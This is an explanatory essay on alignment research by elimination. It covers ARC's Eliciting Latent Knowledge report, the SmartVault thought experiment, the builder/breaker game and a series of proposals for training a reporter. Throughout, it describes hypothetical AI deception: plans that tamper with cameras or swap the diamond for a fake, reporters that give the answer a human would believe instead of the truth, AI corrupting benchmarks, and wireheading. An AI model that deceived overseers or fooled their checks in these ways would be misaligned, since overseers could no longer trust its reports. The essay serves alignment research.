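# Ruling out AI alignment methods: counterexamples, builder and breaker, and whether elimination is progress

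## What it means to rule out an alignment method

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what their developers intend. An alignment method is a procedure for doing this, such as a particular way of choosing training data, scoring a system's outputs or adjusting the system in response. Some researchers work on the problem mainly by elimination. One of them proposes a method, and then the same person or a colleague looks for a counterexample, a situation in which the method would produce the failure it is meant to prevent. When someone finds one, the method is ruled out and the search starts again.

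Testing by counterexample matters because developers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system by hand. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, and run a training process that changes those strengths until the outputs score well on some measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes this process in stages. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples gives the network broad abilities, and post-training then refines it, for instance by rewarding outputs that human judges prefer. The measure usually captures only part of what the developers want. For example, pre-training makes a language model better at predicting the next word, but its developers want accurate and helpful answers.

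### Why a method can look good in training and still fail

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the measurable proxy used in training. Its simplest example is a cow detector trained only on photographs of cows in grassy fields. The detector may come to rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Testing it on more photographs of cows in fields would not expose the problem.

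Their driving example shows how a worse system can get a better score. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so developers score a model on how well it predicts what human drivers did. Suppose, for illustration, that rare hazards make up one situation in 100,000, and that model A's error is 0.01 lower than model B's on ordinary wide roads but 5 higher in hazards. Ordinary roads lower A's average error by about 0.01 relative to B's, and hazards raise it by only about 0.00005, so A scores better even though it is more likely to crash. Better optimisation does not help because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out, even the model with the lowest possible average error can violate an important requirement if the measure gives too little weight to the situations where that requirement applies.

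The *International AI Safety Report* separates two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the measure rewards the wrong thing. One experiment gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without becoming right more often. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going to the coin and going to that spot had earned identical rewards during training, so the training scores could not have shown which one the agent had learned.

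Greater capability can make this harder to catch. A strong coding model can write a sophisticated program that passes every test but still fails on an input nobody tried. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that this kind of failure can occur without deliberate deception if the measure is incomplete and the model is good enough to satisfy it.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), builds a thought experiment around this difficulty, and its setting is now commonly used to test proposals. A building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and mechanical devices, protects a diamond from thieves. An AI operates the devices because they are too complicated for a human to operate well.

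The core of that AI is a predictor, which takes in what the camera shows now and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. Humans judge whether the outcomes in such forecasts are good, and the developers train another model to imitate those judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast looks good, without any human needing to understand the actions.

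A plan can produce a good picture without producing a good outcome. Some of the many plans the search considers may let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. On screen, these look as good as a plan that works. One could install more cameras, and ARC thinks independent sensors are worth having, but it will not rely on them. They may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and it seems dangerous to depend on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

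ARC's alternative is to get answers from the predictor's own internal calculation. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because someone has tampered with it, that calculation must reflect the tampering somewhere. In this limited sense, the predictor knows about the tampering. If evaluators could ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get an answer drawn from that calculation, they could reject the bad plan without understanding how the trick worked. Getting such answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

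The natural first attempt is to add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reuses the predictor's internal calculation to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers cannot train it on hard cases, because human labellers would often get the answers wrong. They can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in the hard ones.

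Whether it does depends on which reporter training finds. To define the possible reporters precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. One can use the net to calculate how probable a variable's values are, given the values of others. The two nets contain different variables. The human's might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might record what occupies each point in space.

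ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's conclusions about what is where into the human's terms. If the predictor has concluded that matter is arranged as a diamond in a robber's pack, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. ARC fears getting a human simulator instead, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a human would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how the two reporters, working perfectly, would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

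| What happens | Human viewer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A plan swaps it for a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and a case like that cannot go into the training set with a correct label, because the labeller would write "yes". The same problem arises for any set of questions that humans can check. Let *h(x, q)* be the answer a human gives to question *q* after watching situation *x*, and suppose training penalises the reporter whenever its answer differs from *h(x, q)*. The human simulator always outputs *h(x, q)*, so its penalty is always zero. The direct translator outputs what the predictor represents as true, which is also *h(x, q)* wherever humans and the predictor are both right, so its penalty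 is zero there too. Nothing in the data then leads gradient descent, the standard algorithm that adjusts a network step by step to lower its penalty, to one reporter over the other. Worse, if a labeller makes a mistake, the direct translator is penalised for being right, while the human simulator copies the mistake and gets no penalty.

When ARC announced the report, it said the core difficulty was learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models, still uses the report's terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" to distinguish what a model represents from what a judge with limited evidence would infer.

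### Four strengths of "ruled out"

ARC would say that training on easy questions is ruled out as a solution to ELK, but "ruled out" can mean at least four things, and they support very different conclusions.

The SmartVault argument shows that a method fails in one imagined case. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real network would reason more messily than a Bayes net, but they still count the case because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. Under the rules of their research game, one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. The argument therefore shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. A developer who wanted a method that works most of the time could accept the whole argument and still use this one. People can also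 disagree about whether an imagined case is plausible, and they have no measurement to settle it. The essay *can we safely automate alignment research* makes the related point that alignment work is easier to evaluate when people can check it with experiments or formal methods than when they have only concepts to go on.

A stronger claim is that a method is impossible under stated assumptions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes ELK with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how events, an agent's decisions and its rewards affect one another. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. Its theorem concerns training procedures that do not distinguish between agents that all perform optimally in the training situations. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in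 some situation outside it, such a procedure may produce an "evaluation simulator", the paper's general version of the human simulator, instead of an honest agent. The paper illustrates this with a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict, and the difference appears only on code whose flaws the engineer would miss.

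A proof like this covers every procedure that meets its conditions, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so it applies much more widely than a story about one vault. But the word "may" in the theorem gives no probability, so the bad agent could be common or extremely rare. The result also doesn't cover training procedures that are not indifferent, for example because they also use evidence from inside the network, and the authors hope that others will try these. The proof further assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the mismatch between diagrams that worries ARC. Dropping that assumption would presumably make the developers' task harder, so doing so seems unlikely to offer a way around the result.

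A method can also be defeated in experiment, when somebody runs it and it fails. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for getting true answers out of language models on tasks that humans cannot check. Some of these techniques train on easy questions and rely on the training carrying over to hard ones, much like the first attempt in the SmartVault. Others use no human labels. Both kinds had done well on standard datasets, which the researchers suspected were too favourable to them. In one challenge, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one solution chosen at random. A technique that tracks agreement instead of correctness will fail this test. The other two challenges used training sets in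 which nearly every example was of one kind, and questions with no objective answer. No technique was reliable on any of the three.

Nobody can call this failure far-fetched, because it occurred, but it is harder to know how far the result generalises. It applies directly to particular techniques on two models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, and someone may find a variant that avoids the failure.

Contrast-consistent search looks inside a language model for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite, confident scores, on the theory that knowledge should behave this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition, and reports experiments in which the method picked up something other than knowledge. The experiments show that the method fails in practice, and the proof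 explains why the failures were not bad luck.

In the weakest sense, a method is ruled out when people have abandoned it. Funding ends, the person who cared about it changes jobs, or colleagues share a hunch that it will not work and never write down why. From outside, this can look like refutation, because nobody is working on the method. But there is no failing case to learn from, and no good reason to keep the question closed. Adam Shimi's April 2022 essay "Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers", written as part of the work of the AI safety company Conjecture, gives a historical reason for caution. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's earth-centred system, so an astronomer who dropped it for that reason would have been wrong despite having decent evidence.

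### When nothing is left standing

Ruling out a candidate is clearly progress when the list of candidates is complete. A mechanic who knows that one of five parts is faulty gets closer to finding it with each part that turns out to work. But nobody has a complete list of alignment methods, and ruling one out does not by itself make any other more likely to work. Nor have the failed methods led to a successful one, as broken schemes in cryptography eventually led to ones that people trust. The *International AI Safety Report* still describes alignment as an open scientific problem.

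Christiano and colleagues hoped to find either a solution to ELK that appears to work on paper and is ready for testing, or a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. The second result would leave them without a method but would still tell people something important. The awkward outcome lies between the two, where each proposal fails on a counterexample but nobody shows that the problem is insoluble.

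Shimi is fairly optimistic about that situation. He would not bet on any current proposal, and he expects many of them to change direction or be abandoned, but he thinks the field is making progress because flawed ideas leave behind better tools and a clearer view of the problem. A commenter on his essay was less sure. The commenter argued that plenty of unpromising ideas in the history of science went on to solve something important, but alignment researchers need to solve this particular problem, so an idea that turns out to be useful for something else is not enough. They disagree about whether removing candidates counts as progress when none is left, which is also the question at issue in all the work that follows.

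## Setting the rules for builder and breaker

Ruling out methods by counterexample only works if people agree on what counts as a counterexample. Without rules, a proposer can dismiss every bad case as far-fetched, and a critic can reject any proposal by imagining a strange enough world. To address this, Christiano and colleagues run their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes how it might fail. One researcher can play both roles.

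### One round of the game

Here is how a round goes for the natural first attempt in the SmartVault:

1. The builder proposes a training method: train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the method might fail: the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, and the two nets differ.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope training will find in that case: the direct translator.
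4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead: the human simulator.
5. The builder can challenge the scenario. They may ask the breaker for more detail, and then point out a contradiction or argue that training would find the wanted reporter after all.

If the challenge succeeds, the breaker looks for a new test case, and if it fails, the builder needs a new method. But before starting over, the builder can often revise the answer to step 3, for instance by borrowing an idea from the breaker's bad reporter.

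The breaker only has to describe how the predictor works and how the human labellers reach their answers. It can leave out details such as who is president, which have no plausible bearing on whether the reporter is honest.

ARC also requires the altered model to run in similar time, do about as well at its original task and need a similar amount of computation to train, and the breaker can win by showing that it doesn't. This stops the builder from simply giving up on plans that people can't understand. If such plans work very well, ARC expects that somebody will have strong incentives to use them anyway, so a safe method that needed much more computation or performed much worse would not remove the danger.

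### What the breaker has to show

A wrong answer is not enough for the breaker to win, because the AI might not know any better. Suppose a plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, and the reporter answers "yes" when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room. The breaker has to argue that:

- The model understands the question. It would be enough if the model could predict what people would say about diamonds and rooms in almost any hypothetical situation.
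- The answer is unambiguously wrong. A human may be unable to follow how the theft happened, but can easily grasp that the diamond is gone.
- The model knows the answer is wrong. This is very likely here, because the model correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, and it does so by working out that a fake will be there.

ARC wants counterexamples in which the reporter's answer is clearly wrong. A case where a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake qualifies, but one where a thief spends years replacing its carbon atoms one by one does not. For the same reason, ARC would not accept a counterexample in which an AI knows that viruses cause flu but its overseers believe in miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. The overseers' idea is too loose for any answer about it to be unambiguously wrong. ARC also sets aside arbitrary failures, such as a reporter that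 answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". ARC expects realistic regularizers, which are training penalties that favour one kind of solution, to deal with those.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows, so people have to judge this themselves. They think this is tolerable for now because the proposals they have looked at fail in cases where the AI plainly knew better. They would count it as significant progress if the only failures left were cases where it was debatable whether the AI knew better.

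Most rounds start with a vague idea, such as labelling only the examples that people are sure about. The breaker first tries to defeat every method that fits the description. If that is too hard, the builder fills in details, which leaves the breaker fewer versions to defeat. Both players can leave things vague as long as they could be more precise if asked, much as mathematicians write informal proofs that they expect they could formalise. If the breaker tries to make a counterexample precise and can't, the players have trusted their intuitions too far.

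### Where the method came from

Earlier the same year, in *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) described working in essentially the same way. He alternates between thinking of an alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it leads to what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction.

One of his stories is the camera tampering that later became the SmartVault problem. He shows how to test it by adding details, each of which gives him a chance to notice that the story is incoherent. For example, the AI might choose settings that create security holes nobody notices, or send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. To explain how this would benefit the AI, he supposes that developers are training it to design a computing cluster, and that it corrupts the benchmarks they use to score the design.

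A commenter on the post compared this to advice in Lynch's (1989) *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*. Distributed computing studies groups of processes that must coordinate, and researchers often try to prove that no algorithm can do a given task. Lynch recommended working alternately on an impossibility proof and an algorithm, switching when stuck. Working only on the proof is a mistake because the task may turn out to be possible. Christiano's failure stories are weaker than impossibility proofs, since each defeats only a proposal or a family of proposals. He comes closer to such a proof when he runs out of new algorithms and tries to combine his stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible.

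Another commenter recognised a technique from programming-language research called counterexample-guided search. The goal is to establish a claim of this form: there is a proposal *x* such that, for every plausible world *y*, *x* is safe in *y*. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose some *x* and start an empty list *Y*.
2. Look for a world *y* in which *x* is unsafe. If there is none, *x* is the answer.
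3. Otherwise add *y* to the list, find a new *x* that is safe in every world on the list, and return to step 2.

This procedure never requires a search over all proposals and all worlds at once, because step 2 holds the proposal fixed and step 3 checks against a short list. Each failed proposal also adds a case that later proposals have to handle. But unlike a computer, which can sometimes establish that no bad *y* exists, a human breaker can only fail to think of one. Christiano's answer was that the field is a long way from having a proposal for which nobody can think of a failure. If it gets there, he would start trying to explain why no failure story is possible.

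### How plausible a failure must be

A commenter on *My research methodology* asked Christiano how his approach differs from others and listed five standards that developers might apply. The last column of the table shows how training on easy questions would do under each standard.

| Standard | Developers accept a method when | Training on easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | They can tell a story about how it works | Passes |
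| Typical case | They have tried hard to think of failures, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome | Unclear |
| Worst case | They have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure | Fails |
| Ordinary paranoia | They have tried hard and can't think of a failure that is logically and physically possible | Fails |
| Security mindset | They can also argue for its safety from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true | Fails |

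The commenter thought Christiano used the worst-case standard, but wondered how it differed from ordinary paranoia. Christiano said he didn't see much difference. He thinks plausibility is a spectrum and there is no need to draw a firm line on it, since the goal is to keep working until even the most plausible remaining failure is obviously implausible. He treats the security mindset as a later stopping point for the same kind of work. There is some difference in practice, because ARC excludes the "banana" reporter even though it is logically and physically possible.

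Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked how Christiano knows that a failure story is good enough for him to go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that his bar is low, because he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

A story can still fail. Imitative generalisation is a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the data. Christiano imagined a case against it in which an AI predicts video by simulating atoms and reads the recorded video off the simulated computer that stores it. Such an AI would never need to learn how atoms relate to the things people care about. He then noticed that this is impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of the simulation. But the same difficulty comes back if the AI uses a less detailed model that is still alien to humans.

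Shah thought the low bar might let the breaker win every time. He offered a story that seems to work against any method: the developers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else, and then that circumstance arises. This story is consistent with what we know about the world. Christiano said that he would start from a story like this but would then have to explain what about the rule and the circumstance makes the AI kill people. He would also check whether some other model would do better in training, because then training would not produce the bad one. He can't specify a billion parameters, so he adds a limited amount of detail and then decides whether the story seems plausible enough.

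Christiano agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah said he didn't think he could apply the method himself. Discretion matters less when the breaker can describe exactly what the model would compute, as with the human simulator.

### Why plan for the worst case

ARC uses the worst-case standard mainly because there may be no time to fix a method that stops working. A method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could break down very quickly, and with little warning, once AI becomes superhuman in key areas. Researchers may not be able to study the problem properly until it is close. ARC therefore wants methods that work however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn.

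The standard is also convenient because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice. Researchers can check many ideas on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Real networks are much messier than these simple cases, but Christiano expects capable ones to include steps that resemble simple reasoning. He hasn't seen any alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning.

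There are other reasons to assume the worst, and Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argues that people often mix them up. The difference shows when someone objects that a scenario is far-fetched:

- If something is optimising against you, the objection fails. Ten smart people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions will probably miss something, because the AI is looking for whatever they would miss.
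- If an undirected process is picking from options that are mostly bad, you should argue about how many of them are bad. If half the models that training might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.
- If you want a general solution, you can agree that the scenario is unlikely. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a scheme that survives this will also survive easier conditions.
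- If there are a hundred unlikely ways for things to go wrong, you can agree that each is unlikely and still think it worth preventing them all. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist who joins the team labelling training data and poisons it.

He adds that extra work probably makes the most difference in worlds where humanity's chances are about even. People who think catastrophe is unlikely should therefore prepare for worlds worse than they expect, while people who think it is likely should work on worlds better than they expect.

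The SmartVault involves both of the first two situations. The vault's AI searches for plans whose forecasts look good, so it may find one that fools the camera even if such plans are rare. But gradient descent, which trains the reporter, doesn't search for ways to fool people. If only a small share of the reporters it could find were human simulators, the method would usually work. ARC can still reject the method for the cryptographer's reason, because it wants one that works whatever gradient descent does.

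### The objection that it throws away good methods

One researcher, in the comments on Shlegeris's post, expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, but was more optimistic that many assumptions grounded in experiments would hold all the way to artificial general intelligence.

The logic of this objection is simple. Let *f(m, w)* measure how well method *m* does in world *w*. A method's worst score can't be higher than its average score:

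min over *w* of *f(m, w)* ≤ average over *w* of *f(m, w)*

Any method that is good enough in the worst world is also good enough on average. But the worst-case standard will reject some methods that would do well in most worlds, and it may reject every method. In ordinary prediction, no method passes. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning algorithm beats all others across every possible problem, so nobody can guarantee good predictions without assuming something about the world.

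Another commenter replied that it depends on what you ask for. Good predictions are impossible in the worst case, but low regret is a sensible goal, where regret is the gap between how well you did and how well the best of some set of alternatives would have done. The commenter hoped that a robot not deliberately murdering you would also be a sensible worst-case goal, though it remains to be seen whether it is feasible. ELK seems to be a problem of this kind. It only requires the AI not to give an answer when it unambiguously knows a better one, so an ignorant AI can still pass.

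ARC also doesn't suggest that developers stop using every method that fails in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues expect that even some of the simplest approaches would play a role in a practical attempt at alignment today, and they think that knowing where a method breaks helps people decide what to measure. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters, so he wanted both kinds of work done in parallel. I think this answers the objection if people use the worst-case standard only to direct theoretical research. It doesn't justify citing a counterexample as a reason not to run an experiment.

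### Playing without the worst-case standard

The game also works with a less demanding standard. In the September 2022 essay "Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion", Abram Demski lets the builder argue that a method is probably safe, but the builder must state the assumptions behind that claim. The breaker can then point to a gap in the reasoning, or describe a counterexample plausible enough to make an assumption less likely than the plan requires.

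Demski sees the players as partners: the breaker guards against accepting a bad plan, and the builder guards against giving up on a good one. He wants the breaker to look for counterexamples that defeat as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can raise only fiddly technical objections, that suggests the basic idea is sound enough to be worth making precise.

The term "deconfusion" in Demski's title comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page. It means getting to the point where you can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Demski noticed that words such as "agent", "values" and "optimization" keep coming up when people play the game on alignment. If a round stalls because nobody can say exactly what one of these words means, the players have found a concept that needs work.

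He also warns against reading a breaker's objections as predictions. Researchers often bring up wireheading, in which an AI trained by reward takes control of its own reward signal, and a newcomer might think they are confident it will happen. They raise it because reward signals can't rule it out. If a builder's plan depended on AIs wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if they don't.

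A commenter on the essay thought that the game still leads people astray, because players keep assuming that each speculative danger is real and end up exploring a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. For example, a breaker might say that an AI trained by reward will learn to model its own training process and manipulate it. The commenter guessed that a network first trained by prediction and imitation would not model its training in that much detail early on, and thought that experiments could substantially narrow the uncertainty. Players who treat the danger as decisive may drop simple reward training and design something far more complicated without finding out whether they needed to.

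Demski replied that the rules already allow for this, because the builder can answer a counterexample by testing the assumption. The commenter accepted that the complaint was about how people tend to play, but the two still disagreed about how much such a test would prove. Demski found the commenter's guess reasonable for smaller networks, but suspected that a large enough network might already contain the unwanted solution at the start of training. He doubted that experiments on today's systems could settle what much more capable ones will do, and compared relying on them to working out what lies beyond a hill by looking only at the near side.

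## Running the game: from better training data to a mismatch of concepts

Christiano and colleagues play several rounds of this game under the worst-case standard. In the first rounds, the builder changes only the data that trains the reporter. Each new dataset rules out the previous bad reporter, and the breaker then describes a better-informed one that the dataset does not rule out.

### The breaker's test case

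The breaker supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A variable can be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on one wire. Given the first part of the video and the planned actions, the predictor calculates the probability of each combination of values for the other variables, including what the rest of the video will show. The human sees the actions and the whole video, and infers what probably happened.

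Some made-up numbers show how the two can disagree. Suppose that tampering always leads to a theft and makes the camera show the diamond anyway. Without tampering, there is a 50% chance that a thief gets the diamond, and the camera shows the truth. The predictor recognises a memory trick in the plan and puts the chance of tampering at 99%. The human doesn't know the trick and puts it at 0.1%. If the video shows a diamond, the probability that the diamond is really there is:

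- for the predictor, (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99) ≈ 0.5%
- for the human, (0.999 × 0.5) / (0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001) ≈ 99.8%

A direct translator answers 0.5% and a human simulator answers 99.8%.

To translate, the reporter needs a function that computes each of the human's variables from the predictor's. If the predictor records what occupies every point in space, the reporter can search those points for the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues can't say in general what these functions are, or prove that they exist. They only need cases where the right answer is clear, and they spell one out using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

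In this version, the predictor knows the rules and assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid. Humans see only how many cells are alive in each 1000-by-1000 block. They think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell thing that moves diagonally, which they infer from changes in the counts. Let *P(τ)* be the predictor's probability for history *τ*. Asked whether object *o* is at a given place and time, the two reporters calculate:

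- direct translator: the sum over *τ* of *P(τ)* × (1 if *τ* has *o*'s cell pattern at that place and time, otherwise 0)
- human simulator: the sum over *τ* of *P(τ)* × (the probability a human would give to *o* being there after seeing the counts from *τ*)

If two histories produce the same counts, the human's probability in the second formula is the same for both, even if only one of them contains the object.

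### Whether a simplified world is a fair test

Christiano and colleagues think a reporter should pass this test, even though nobody expects a real network to be one large Bayes net. It would be strange, they think, for a reporter to work on realistic predictors but fail on a simple one, especially when they can describe what an honest reporter would do there. They also tried other simple cases, including predictors that reason by logical deduction, and found similar counterexamples in each.

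They allow that messiness could change when a problem appears. In a simplified example, a method that works until a Bayes net has a billion parameters might work on a messy AI until it has a trillion, because most of the messy AI's parameters would be used for other things. That difference would matter a lot to a developer who never plans to train anything larger, but it doesn't help a builder who has promised a method that works at any scale.

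The test is better at rejecting proposals than at approving them. If a proposal passed, ARC would move on to messier systems and eventually to experiments.

### Training on easy questions

The builder first proposes training only on questions that people can answer confidently. A reasonable argument for this is that the predictor already has to represent what is going on, so the most natural way to answer may be to report that. But the training doesn't guarantee this result, because the human simulator fits the training answers equally well.

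One might conclude that the labels need to be more accurate, since a single mistake favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a secondary problem, and they have several ideas for it:

- They could penalise an answer only if people are confident that some alternative is better. An honest answer would then rarely get a penalty.
- An AI critic could point out ways in which a label might be wrong, so that people leave doubtful cases unlabelled.
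- Developers could look for the few examples that most influence the reporter, and relabel or remove them.

They also expect that if training already favored the direct translator, it would still find that reporter despite a small enough number of labeling mistakes. If 10,000 examples were enough, for instance, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. But even perfect labels on easy questions would fit both reporters equally well. To distinguish them, the builder needs cases that would fool an observer but that somebody can still label correctly.

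### Letting a human operate the vault

The next proposal gets such cases by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator then writes the labels.

Suppose a person looking for vulnerabilities in the camera's software could find a hundred. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer now gets a penalty, because the operator labeled the example as tampering. The direct translator usually gets it right, though an operator may sometimes fool the predictor too.

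The breaker responds with a reporter that still uses human concepts but reasons with them much more thoroughly, like an observer who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect reasoning of this kind isn't feasible, because an operator could, for example, encrypt a message that an observer would need an exponentially long time to decipher. So the breaker uses a reporter that reasons as well as it can. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, it must have spotted the vulnerability, and the breaker argues that this reporter would spot it as well. The reporter would therefore miss the operator's tampering only when the predictor had missed it, and then the direct translator would be wrong too, so no training example favours the direct translator any more.

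Once the more capable AI takes over, it may find an attack that no human operator could have planned. For example, a quirk of transistors might let it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, for reasons that human physics doesn't cover. The direct translator would report the tampering, but a reporter limited to human concepts would not.

The builder could challenge this argument in two places. One is the claim that thorough reasoning with human concepts catches everything the predictor catches in training. The predictor may have reached its conclusion through reasoning that the reporter can't follow in the time available. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has subtleties here, and the builder later tries to exploit them by penalising slow reporters.

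The builder could also ask why a reporter that has learned to predict an operator's labels would still model a human as being in charge, since that would mean the operator had found the transistor attack by luck. Christiano and colleagues agree that this isn't the most likely explanation. But training would have included nothing so improbable, so they think the reporter could plausibly generalise in this way. They add that the more likely explanation may lead to worse behaviour, because it might be that a smarter AI has killed the operator and taken over the controls.

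The operator's labels remove one weakness, which is that observers don't think of everything. They can't help with what no human knows.

### Teaching people with AI assistants

People can learn new things, so the builder proposes using AI assistants to speed this up. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean any ordinary way people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. The assistants would help a person do this, and the person would then operate the vault with the best understanding available. If that person has learned the transistor trick, they can use it and label the result correctly, and a reporter that relies on the old human concepts gets a penalty.

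The assistants might themselves be unsafe. Some proposals for training them safely, such as debate, break a task into parts small enough for people to check, but these may not work. The breaker lets the builder assume that these proposals work and that the assistants describe their findings as honestly as they can. Christiano had already looked for problems with the proposals, and thought the most severe ones remained even on this assumption.

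The breaker then points out that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to learn than science. Gradient descent makes whatever changes to the predictor improve its forecasts, while science extends people's picture of the world through steps they understand, so there is no particular reason for the two to reach the same knowledge equally efficiently. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version of it could take much less computation than training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

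If so, people couldn't learn everything that the vault's AI knows with the available resources. The breaker's new reporter answers as well as it can using the most advanced picture of the world that assisted science can reach with those resources. It does well in training but fails when the AI uses something beyond that picture.

### How much depends on the cost limit

This counterexample relies on the limit on extra computation, which the builder could contest. Under that limit, training a solution can take only slightly more computation than training the unaligned benchmark, which is the AI developers would get by training for performance alone. Ideally, the extra computation would also grow more slowly than the computation needed for the benchmark.

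Suppose the benchmark takes 100 units of resources to train and the builder may use another 10. If teaching people everything the benchmark has learned takes 1,000 units, they will miss a lot of it, and the bad reporter can fail on what they miss. If it takes 8 units, the counterexample fails. So the builder could win by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would be a valid move, but they don't see how to make the argument. The breaker can answer "no" each time the builder asks whether people could have learned some fact by some method. This seems to me one of the weaker points in the sequence, because the breaker supports that "no" with an analogy and doesn't estimate the resources needed.

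The builder could also reject the limit. Some people who are optimistic about alignment expect developers to get by with weaker AIs, trained on tasks that people can check piece by piece, until those AIs help find something better, so a slower method would be good enough for them. ARC bases the limit on a prediction about competition, that somebody would probably build the more capable system anyway. Someone who expects developers to coordinate could accept every technical step in the counterexample and still choose assisted science.

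The limit blocks other ideas too. A builder might want to train the predictor itself to think in human concepts, so that there would be nothing to translate. If this makes its forecasts worse, the rules forbid it. Even without the limit, assisted science might fail, because people might never discover the relevant fact, however long they had, or because the assumption that the assistants are honest might be wrong.

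### Adopting the model that predicts best

If gradient descent learns more cheaply than science, people could try to use what it finds. Imitative generalisation, which Christiano had already tested against an AI that simulates atoms, is a way of doing this:

1. Consider the changes that people could make to their own Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a person, with AI assistants, would make after adopting a given change.
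3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

One way to write the third step is to choose the change *z* that maximises

log *P(z)* + the sum over examples of log *P(outcome | z)*

where *P(z)* is how probable people find the change to begin with, and *P(outcome | z)* is the probability that a person using it would give to what actually happened. A person then operates the vault and labels the results using the improved net. If the search works, this is the best net that the budget can buy, whether or not science could have reached it. The previous bad reporter no longer matches the labels.

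Christiano and colleagues consider this even more speculative than the assistants, but the breaker again lets the builder assume that the technical problems are solvable. The builder hopes that the search will add new concepts, such as transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" meaning what they did before. But the net that forecasts best may not contain those variables, or it may keep them and change what they stand for. The second outcome could be worse if nobody notices. People with this net could make excellent forecasts of the video and still have no way to label whether the diamond was in the room.

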